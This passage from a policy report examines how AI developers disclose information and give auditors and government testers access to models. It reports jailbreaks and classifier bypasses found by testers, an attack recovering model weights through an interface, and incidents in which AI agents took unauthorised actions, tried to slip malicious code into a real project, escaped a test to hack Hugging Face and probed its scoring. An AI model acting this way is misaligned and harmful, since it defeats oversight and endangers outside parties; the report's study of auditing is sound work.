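| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Computing used in the final training run | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
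| Code and prompts for repeating its safeguard tests | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Detailed figures on how much people use the model | 0 |

Twelve companies publish benchmark scores, but nobody discloses the overlap between training data and tests, so readers can't tell how much contamination has inflated the scores. Wan and colleagues suggest that the gap between the first two rows exists because good capability results help to sell a model, while risk results may attract lawsuits. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* similarly found high scores for documentation that makes a model easier and more appealing for customers to use.

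Trade secrets explain only some of what companies leave out. IBM satisfied all 34 indicators on how it built its model, including data sources and computing, and has stayed in business. But its model was small and cheap by frontier standards, so its methods were presumably worth less to rivals. The companies thought to use the most computing were also the most secretive about it, which is consistent with their having more to lose. Competition is a weak reason to withhold evidence on whether safeguards work, since Anthropic and OpenAI published such evidence while facing about as much competition as anyone.

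### What disclosure costs and what rivals can infer

Written disclosures take fairly little time and money. Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks to answer the 100 questions, and up to two more on request, though one company declined because its team was too busy. New York will also charge large developers for the running costs of its new office. The state's fines, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, are small compared with the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". The legal risk of disclosure is probably a bigger deterrent. A patient's lawyer could use a written admission that the model drops decimal points, and Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data.

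Rivals can learn quite a lot from ordinary-looking numbers. IBM disclosed that one of its models cost about $10 million, of which $4 million went to data processing and only $2 million to the final pre-training run. These figures help anyone budgeting for a similar model.

Rivals can also combine numbers. Training a standard language model takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A rival that knows any two of these can work out the third. Suppose a developer publishes that it used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 200 billion parameters. The rival can infer that it trained on about 50 trillion tokens, even if the developer considers that figure a secret. If the rival knows only that the model has between 100 and 500 billion parameters, the answer could be anything from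 20 to 100 trillion. So the ranges in the EU form protect developers reasonably well, at almost no cost to the hospital-software firm. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which makes the inference harder still.)

Private documentation narrows the audience but doesn't exclude rivals altogether. A rival developer that also sells medical software can ask for the same documentation as any other customer if it intends to build some of that software on the model.

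### Why a deployer can't check what it reads

Suppose the developer claims in its documentation that the model gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 dosing questions wrong. The hospital-software firm can test this by asking the model its own questions. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent questions would be 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% only at about 3,000 questions. A pharmacist would have to check all 3,000 answers, and the firm would need to repeat the test whenever the model changed. The firm might not know when the model had changed. Wan and colleagues name six companies, including Amazon and Meta, that don't disclose how they manage and retire versions of their models.

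Many claims in a developer's documentation can't be tested by querying the model. For example, the documentation may state that the developer kept its test questions out of the training data, or that doctors spent 200 hours trying to make the model fail. To check such claims, another firm would need the training data or the developer's internal records, which written disclosure lets the developer keep private.

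The law offers a partial substitute by punishing false statements. California and New York forbid materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. These provisions don't cover dosing errors, so a hospital-software firm that relied on a false error rate would have to seek a remedy under its contract and general law on misleading claims.

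## Structured access: testing a model without receiving it

An auditor can test the model instead of relying on the developer's documentation, and the developer doesn't have to hand over the weights. The developer can keep the model on its own computers, let the auditor send in questions or run deeper tests, and return only the results.

Such arrangements are called *structured access*. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines the term as a controlled interaction that stops users from doing harm with a model and from escaping the controls by modifying or reproducing it. The approach works because a model is both information and a tool. Anyone who receives the weights can copy them, pass them on or remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take them back. An interface lets someone use the model without receiving the weights, and the developer can close the account later.

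Shevlane thinks releasing part of a model is rarely a good compromise. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would give offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but people who found a substitute online had full use of it.

### More than a customer gets

Commercial interfaces are already a form of structured access, and Shevlane's early examples include the one OpenAI built for GPT-3. But developers design these interfaces for customers rather than testers. The safeguards stay on, so a tester may be unable to tell whether the model can't do something or a filter stopped it. Query limits can leave too few results to draw conclusions from, and the developer may replace the model during a test.

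*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what access researchers need, drawing on published safety research and interviews with AI researchers. It recommends that developers build a separate research interface for people they trust. The interface would show the scores the model gives to possible next words, allow fine-tuning, and keep old versions available after new ones come out. It would also offer families of related models, so that a researcher could check whether a fault disappears in larger ones. The paper's guiding rule is to give researchers only the access their work requires.

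An open release allows most of these tests too, but everyone who downloads the model keeps a permanent copy.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues distinguish what an evaluator can do with a model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. They meant the levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make weapons, but the levels also fit the hospital example fairly well.

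| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, full reasoning traces, earlier versions from training, a version not trained to refuse requests, safety filters on or off | Word probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, freer fine-tuning, direct access to the filters |
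| Information | System prompt, tools, topics left out of the training data, brief statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work | Internal test methods, tool and sampling settings | Full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds, attack prompts used in safety training |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

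The time row doesn't quite match the paper's description of AL1, in which evaluators have too little time to design new tests or repeat old ones. Even so, 20 days would improve on recent practice. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a pharmacist needs three minutes to mark an answer, marking 1,000 answers takes 50 hours, so a one-week window could close before the auditor knew which prompts to rerun.

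At AL1, the auditor can run all 1,000 prompts and read the reasoning behind each wrong dose. A trace might show that the model copied 0.5 mg from a table as 5 mg and then did the arithmetic correctly, though traces don't always reflect how a model reached its answer. By testing earlier versions, the auditor could also find out roughly when in training the flaw appeared. The developer exposes its full reasoning traces, an outline of its safeguards, and a version of the model that will answer dangerous requests. The developer's staff must prepare that version, set up accounts and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one liaison.

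AL2 lets the auditor measure near misses. Suppose the model gives the right dose on a certain prompt 98% of the time. The auditor would have to run the prompt 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing an error, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. With word probabilities, the auditor could see the 2% risk in one run if the model answers directly. If the model reasons first, the probabilities depend on that reasoning, so the auditor would still need several runs. AL2 also allows fine-tuning tests.

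In return, the developer reveals clues to the model's size and architecture, and reveals more about how its filters respond to attacks. Its staff have to run a fine-tuning service without the usual restrictions, keep the resulting models secure, and explain how the developer ran its own tests.

At AL3, the auditor can use gradients to search for table layouts that make the model drop a decimal point. Activations might show whether the model registers the decimal point and then loses it, or never registers it. The breakdown of the training data might suggest a cause, such as badly scanned drug tables. The developer exposes nearly everything except a copy of the weights, and an evaluator might reconstruct some of the weights from the activations and gradients. This level probably requires the most work from the developer's staff, who would have to build an interface for such tests, supervise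 a longer evaluation and control access to confidential documents. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model. Secure enclaves are one proposed way to allow such testing.

The hospital-software firm could probably learn most of what it needs from AL1 and word probabilities. AL3 would mainly help the developer find and fix the cause. But even AL3 covers only the developer's side, and the software's behaviour also depends on things the hospital-software firm controls. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists these as logs, system prompts, stores of documents that the model consults, and records of its use of other tools. The auditor would have to request these separately from the firm, which has secrets of its own.

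### What counts as "appropriate" access in the EU

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators of models with systemic risk "appropriate" access, information and time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but otherwise barely defines the term in practice. Developers can meet the standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods.

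Charnock and colleagues match these three terms to AL1, AL2 and AL3. The matching is their own interpretation, based on what developers have publicly reported giving evaluators, and they warn that following best practice isn't necessarily enough to comply. The standard is also somewhat circular, because best practice depends on what developers already accept. If they all gave evaluators very little access, that might count as best practice.

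According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers can avoid outside evaluation by showing either that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or that they were unable to appoint a qualified evaluator. The hospital auditor gains little from the Code because its evaluations are about systemic risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. An auditor interested in drug doses still has to negotiate access.

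### Whether black-box testing is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is insufficient for several reasons, besides the fact that no one can try every input. One is that the auditor sees the combined behaviour of the model and its filters, and can't study them separately. Another is that a developer that has seen the test can fix just the answers the test covers.

White-box methods speed up the search for failures. They also allow stronger attacks that use the model's internals, and if the model withstands these, the auditor has better grounds for confidence in it. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that the model doesn't normally display.

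AL1 addresses part of this argument, because it includes reasoning traces and lets evaluators switch the filters off. But evaluators who find no failures at AL1 still can't tell whether the model has none or their questions missed them.

There is a reasonable case for black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and defends it as useful in its own right, because the outputs are direct evidence of what the system does in practice, the same test works on any model, and the developer takes fewer risks. Bucknall and Trager found in 2023 that many evaluations needed only a model's outputs, preferably after some fine-tuning, though the researchers they interviewed thought it important to go beyond such tests.

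How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. A good sample of outputs can support the claim that a model gets about 1 in 200 ordinary dosing questions wrong. But black-box tests, however many the auditor runs, are weak evidence that nobody can get the model to help make a weapon, because that claim covers every possible input, including those that a determined attacker would find.

### Why developers refuse

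Some developers have disputed the need for deeper access. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying the EU in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

Other, more concrete objections include the risks of reverse engineering, leaked attacks and embarrassing behaviour becoming public. Preparing and supervising the tests also takes skilled staff, and a long evaluation can delay a release. The results can become outdated if the developer keeps changing the model during testing.

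Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with expiring accounts, records of everything the evaluator does, non-disclosure agreements, and tests on the developer's premises where necessary. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. But Brundage and colleagues wrote in the same month that access to model internals was still highly limited and depended on the developer's discretion.

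### What government testers received

Two government bodies, the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have had some of the best-documented deep access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave AISI access to unreleased safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger, and OpenAI turned off the system that would normally have banned AISI's accounts.

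AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI fixed faults in its products, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers. The teams met about once a week from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI built special test configurations. This kind of access takes a lot of staff time on both sides.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that looked useless to an attacker at first. CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent and could then take over the computer session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

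Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the company's safety classifiers. Anthropic gave both organizations early versions of the classifiers, models with protection ranging from none to full, details of the safeguards' design, lists of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores during testing. The testers found that they could get a request past a classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also found a general-purpose jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that one attack would have left the system open to similar ones.

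On Charnock and colleagues' scale, this access was AL1 with parts of AL2. Neither company mentions sharing weights, activations or gradients. The results suggest that developers can get many useful findings from fairly modest access, at least when the testers are skilled and stay for months. It's harder to say how much the extra access contributed, because nobody ran the same tests without it. OpenAI notes that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for attackers to find without such access. These failures may be worth fixing, but they make the safeguards look weaker than they would be in ordinary use.

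In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers may provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The news outlet MeriTalk reports that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

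Later that year, AISI's tests of hacking ability showed that removing a model's safeguards for a tester can also put people outside the test at risk. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In one case, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using invented identities to win over a maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. According to OpenAI, whose model took two unsanctioned actions, the testers hadn't explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring.

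Weeks later, Anthropic released the next model, Mythos 5.1, without first giving AISI access. The same underlying model was generally available as Claude Fable 5.1, which AISI could presumably have used like any customer. But Fable 5.1 blocks some of the sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Mythos 5.1 allows, and that kind of work is much of what a government tester needs to examine.

Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US testers had examined them. The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure first. By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reported dispute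 was not about trade secrets. Because AISI's access was voluntary, it could lose that access for reasons no confidentiality agreement would address.

### What an interface leaks

An interface keeps the weights on the developer's computers, but the model's outputs still carry information about those weights. A language model's last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every possible next word. Patterns in those scores can reveal how long the list is and even the layer's weights.

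Charnock and colleagues cite an attack of this kind that Carlini and colleagues published in 2024. Carlini's team recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models through the ordinary commercial interface, for less than $20 in fees. They also worked out the width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is the length of its internal list. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder.

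The attack didn't recover the other layers, so nobody could have run a stolen copy of the model. But a rival could use the width to estimate the model's size. A standard language model with *L* layers and width *d* has roughly 12 × *L* × *d*² parameters, so a rival that learns the width is 2,048 and guesses there are 24 layers would estimate about 1.2 billion parameters. At AL2, evaluators receive word probabilities directly, so developers have some reason to be more careful with evaluators than with customers.

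*Distillation* copies a model's abilities without recovering its weights. A rival collects many of the model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Answers that include the full reasoning make better training material, which is a good reason for developers to show customers only summaries of the reasoning.

An auditor at AL1 sees the full reasoning, so each answer it receives could be more useful to a rival than an answer sold to a customer. But 1,000 answers about drug doses wouldn't help anyone much in building a general-purpose competitor. Paying customers receive far more output, and a rival can become a customer. The auditor therefore probably adds little to the distillation risk that the developer already takes by selling access.

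Developers can limit both kinds of copying by capping the number of queries and watching for suspicious patterns. Shevlane counts this monitoring among the advantages of keeping a model behind an interface. But it requires the developer to look at what users send, including the auditor's secret test. The auditor could ask the developer to switch off its logs, but the developer would then lose one of its main ways of detecting copying.

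## Outside assessors who see confidential material

An auditor who tests a model through an interface can count the wrong doses it gives but can't tell what the developer knew about them. The developer may have found the decimal-point flaw months ago and decided not to fix it. Evidence of that would be in meeting notes, incident reports and staff members' memories, which the developer is unlikely to make public.

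A developer could show confidential safety material to a few outside assessors under a confidentiality contract. The assessors read the material, question staff and publish a judgement. Another firm, such as one that makes hospital software, can then read their conclusion, for example that the developer followed its own rules when it released the model, but can't see most of the evidence. It has to trust the assessors, much as investors trust a company's financial auditors.

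A review of confidential material may include tests of the model, but it requires more trust than remote testing does. Anyone with the same interface could repeat a remote test to check the error rate, but anyone repeating a judgement about confidential documents would need access to them.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The similarly named AL1 to AL3 describe only how much access a tester gets. The costs are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

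| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Interface access to several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
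| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections as well, with several independent teams | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet | Several million dollars a year |

In the hospital case, an AAL-1 auditor would mostly have to rely on the developer's account of how it tested doses. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of those tests, and might notice that the developer had reported only the favourable ones. The auditor would also check that the model being examined is the one customers get.

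Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can still mislead. For example, the developer might run another version with weaker filters for a large customer. They also want findings to lapse when the model or its safeguards change, which would help a hospital-software firm that uses the model but doesn't always hear about updates.

In January 2026, "Frontier AI Auditing" recommended AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), the lowest of four levels, for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible.

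### Clean teams, reading rooms and independence

The higher levels expose far more of the developer's secrets, so Brundage and colleagues borrow some protections from company mergers. Two rivals planning to merge need to study each other's confidential figures, but they go back to competing if the deal fails. They therefore give the figures to a *clean team*, whose members stay out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Under such a rule, an assessor could read the developer's training recipe but couldn't then advise a rival on training.

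Clean teams often work in a *clean room*, a reading room or isolated computer system that records what people open and lets nothing out. (A data clean room is a different system, which answers agreed queries on combined data.) For AI audits, the equivalents include monitored laptops, supervised work at the developer's offices, and showing the most sensitive documents to only part of the audit team. The developer can also divide the material among several auditors, or have an AI model summarise whatever is too sensitive to show. But the developer would presumably be running that model, and a summary is only useful if the auditor has some reason to trust it.

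A room on the developer's premises protects the developer's secrets better than it protects the auditor's. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer can't monitor, and a commitment from the developer not to keep or train on the auditor's prompts without consent. They suggest planting marked items among the prompts so that the auditor can check later whether a model was trained on them.

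A reading room also contains only what the developer chooses to put in it. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the developer, as financial auditors do.

The independence rules also come largely from finance. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result. Lead auditors own no shares in the developer, and other members of the team disclose any they hold. Audit firms keep consulting separate from auditing, and people who move between a developer and an auditor wait out a cooling-off period. Audit firms should also avoid depending on any one client. Other professions often limit a single client's share to 10% or 15% of annual fees. With a 15% limit, an auditor with no other income would need at least seven clients, and Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI may have too few developers for this.

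The full report would go to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

### Assessors inside the developer

In an *embedded assessment*, independent assessors get roughly the same access as employees who do similar work, and they usually work at the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers start hosting these assessments now.

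They concentrate on how developers use AI internally, for example to write code or run experiments. Embedded assessors could check whether the developer's monitoring covers the AI agents that matter, whether staff follow up on alerts, whether agents can get around the limits placed on them, and whether models behave deceptively at any stage of training. A remote tester would need the developer to build a copy of its systems, and couldn't easily tell whether the copy was accurate or up to date. An embedded assessor can also follow up on surprises more easily. In the hospital case, the assessor could find the engineer who closed the bug report about decimal points and ask why.

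METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the employee found several previously unknown weaknesses, at least one of which would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessors.

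When assessors are embedded in the developer's offices, the developer doesn't have to send them login details over the internet and risk a leak through poor security at their end. But embedded assessors may overhear conversations and see screens unrelated to their work. The developer can seat them away from unrelated projects, issue them its own laptops and check their notes before they leave. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a waiting period before an assessor may join a competitor. With strong enough restrictions, they argue, an assessor could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to go straight to a rival.

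Courts can also force the disclosure of confidential material. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Contracts can require assessors to warn the developer of such a demand and ask the court for confidential treatment, but a contract can't override a court order.

The other danger is capture, where assessors come to see things as the company does or avoid upsetting it. This can happen even to honest assessors, who may share an office with the people they are judging and need the company's goodwill to come back. To counter this, Charnock and colleagues propose that both sides agree on access in advance and that the assessor publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the assessor would say whether any redaction affected the conclusions.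 Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body.

A contract could let the developer withdraw before the assessor publishes anything. This would reassure nervous developers, but it would also let them keep a bad review from being published.

### What METR saw at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of METR's reviews in 2026 show what terms developers have accepted. In the first, METR examined Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In the second, METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

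| | Anthropic's risk report | OpenAI's escaped agents |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | A small METR team | Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research |
| Access | Shared documents and a joint chat channel, for about three weeks | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits |
| Material seen | The unredacted report, a draft internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Over 70,000 messages and files posted by agents, about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning, answers from staff |
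| Developer's control over the text | Redaction, and a general veto | Redaction of anything non-public except the broad scope and terms |
| Published | Reviews of two versions of the report | A report on the agents' behaviour |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but calls some of the evidence weak. For example, Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had first given a more positive answer and changed it after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

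Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and added to others. Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan of its training tasks for bad incentives had failed on 4% of them, but that staff had checked those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, so METR downgraded its criticism on this point. Anthropic also admitted to flaws in one of its experiments, which made METR slightly more suspicious of the others. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant and six minor criticisms. METR published reviews of both versions, so readers can see which criticisms the revision addressed.

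The review also gave readers a second opinion on Anthropic's redactions, which they normally couldn't judge. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public report. METR thought publishing them would have harmed the company somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little harm. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out things it had said only in private correspondence.

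Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review as well. METR reworded one minor criticism to reveal less about how training had changed since the previous model. It says nothing important to its conclusions was lost.

OpenAI set narrower terms for the investigation reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The scope excluded, among other things, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and planned fixes. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and they had so much text to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they considered often unreliable.

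The investigators got more access than OpenAI had first planned. After an initial two-day visit, they pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. The public learned that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the investigators' analysis is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own technical report is 37.

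METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about how OpenAI influenced the text. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty quotations to protect its intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. It also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. METR acknowledges that wanting to stay on good terms with developers, and not to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, affected some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

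On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. This is a fair objection to the word "independent". The investigation's narrow scope also left out whether the safeguards are good enough, which is probably what a customer most wants to know. Without the investigation, though, OpenAI's own account would have been almost the only one.

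### What an employee may tell an assessor

A contract between a developer and an assessor doesn't settle what each employee may say. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

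OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain them further.

The three researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety.

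Whichever account is right, the case shows why embedded assessment is difficult. A developer can't let each employee decide alone which secrets to share with an assessor, but assessors will learn much less from employees who fear for their jobs. Informal conversation is one of the main advantages of working on site, but Charnock and colleagues also list it among the main ways secrets leak.

A developer could reduce the uncertainty by writing down what staff may discuss with assessors, which channels they may use, and whom to ask if unsure. Brundage and colleagues would add protected channels for whistleblowers. Even then, an employee and a manager could honestly disagree about whether a detail was sensitive.

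### Can outsiders trust the judgement?

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

Assessors paid by the developer have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues compare this to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, and suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay instead. Insurers look promising because they lose money if an assessment is too lenient, but there is little evidence so far on which arrangement works best. METR's policy is to take no payment for such assessments. During the August investigation it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, but used it to analyse the evidence.

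Assessors' dependence on developers for access is harder to remove, because a developer that volunteers for assessment can choose someone else next time. A legal requirement helps only partly. Illinois' SB 315 makes large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Charnock and colleagues, but a developer could still look for a lenient one. An oversight body could choose the assessor instead. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

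Vetoes distort the public record even if developers seldom use them. Suppose assessors complete ten reviews, six of them favourable, and developers block two of the four unfavourable ones. Readers then see six favourable reviews out of eight, or 75% instead of 60%. They can't correct for this unless they know that the blocked reviews took place. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on confidential information from several companies, and any company could leave silently before approving the use of its material.

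The argument for such terms is that developers might otherwise refuse to take part. METR says they improve on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports for approval, but admits that they don't provide robust accountability. In future, it wants developers to be able to do no more than redact reports. An easy partial fix in the meantime is to let the assessor say publicly that a review is under way. Anthropic let METR do this throughout the Opus 4.6 review, so people would have noticed if the review had never been published.

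Qualified assessors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, including 21 to 50 at METR. Placing three assessors permanently with each of five developers would take 15 people, or at least 30% of METR's staff. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, accrediting auditors and hiring specialists as subcontractors. They think this could probably supply enough people for broad coverage at the lower assurance levels, but not for every developer at the highest ones. If governments expand audit requirements faster than the supply of good auditors grows, developers will probably get careless audits.

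The shortage means the same few assessors visit several rivals, and they learn more with each visit. Cooling-off periods don't address this, since the assessors aren't changing jobs. Using a separate team for each developer would help, but a small organisation may not have enough people. METR already carries confidential evidence from one review of Anthropic to the next, which is fairly harmless when both reviews concern the same company. Its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) drew again on the five redacted passages from the earlier report.

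Using what an assessor learned from one developer to assess a rival is sometimes even desirable. An auditor who has found the decimal-point flaw in one developer's model will test the next developer's model for it, and patients will be safer. But the choice of test may reveal something about the first developer to the second. Contracts should therefore specify which lessons assessors may use in later assessments. Developers will probably agree more readily to the reuse of lessons about a flaw they have already fixed than about a training method.

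## Neutral bodies and direct exchange between rival developers

A *neutral body* is a third party whose job is to pass lessons between firms. It receives confidential information from several firms and passes on only what they have agreed to share. Assessors who visit several developers may also carry lessons from one to the next, but that isn't their job. Aviation and the car industry already have neutral bodies.

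Suppose several developers send a neutral body their reports of wrong drug doses. The body collects the reports in a common format so that members can compare them. It removes the names of developers and hospitals, and may show members only totals. It also limits how members use the information. For example, they might be allowed to use it to fix a flaw but not to mention it in a sales pitch. The body enforces these rules, perhaps by suspending a member that reads the reports but never contributes any.

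In a small group, even a published total can reveal a firm's figure. With two developers, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. If three developers found 12, 18 and 30 errors and the body published the total of 60, the first would learn only that the other two found 48 between them.

A neutral body also requires far fewer contracts than direct exchange. Six firms that deal with each other directly need 15 agreements, one for each pair, but they need only six if each firm signs with the body. For ten firms, the numbers are 45 and ten.

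A neutral body doesn't judge whether a model is safe, which is an auditor's job. Unlike a regulator, it also can't force a firm to hand anything over, so if a developer keeps the decimal-point flaw to itself, the body will probably never hear of it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They modelled it on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are unclear. Firms may tell such a body less than they would tell one that only passes on warnings, because it would also judge them.

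### The Frontier Model Forum

The best-known neutral body for frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. The industry funds it, so it may be neutral among its members but not between them and everyone else.

In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three categories of information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists them:

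- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or weaknesses to poisoned training data.
- *Threats* are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who is behind the attempts and what methods they use.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

The decimal-point flaw probably falls outside the agreement, because the Forum describes the whole exchange as limited to major risks to national security and public safety, even though the first category includes flaws that affect a model's "intended functionality".

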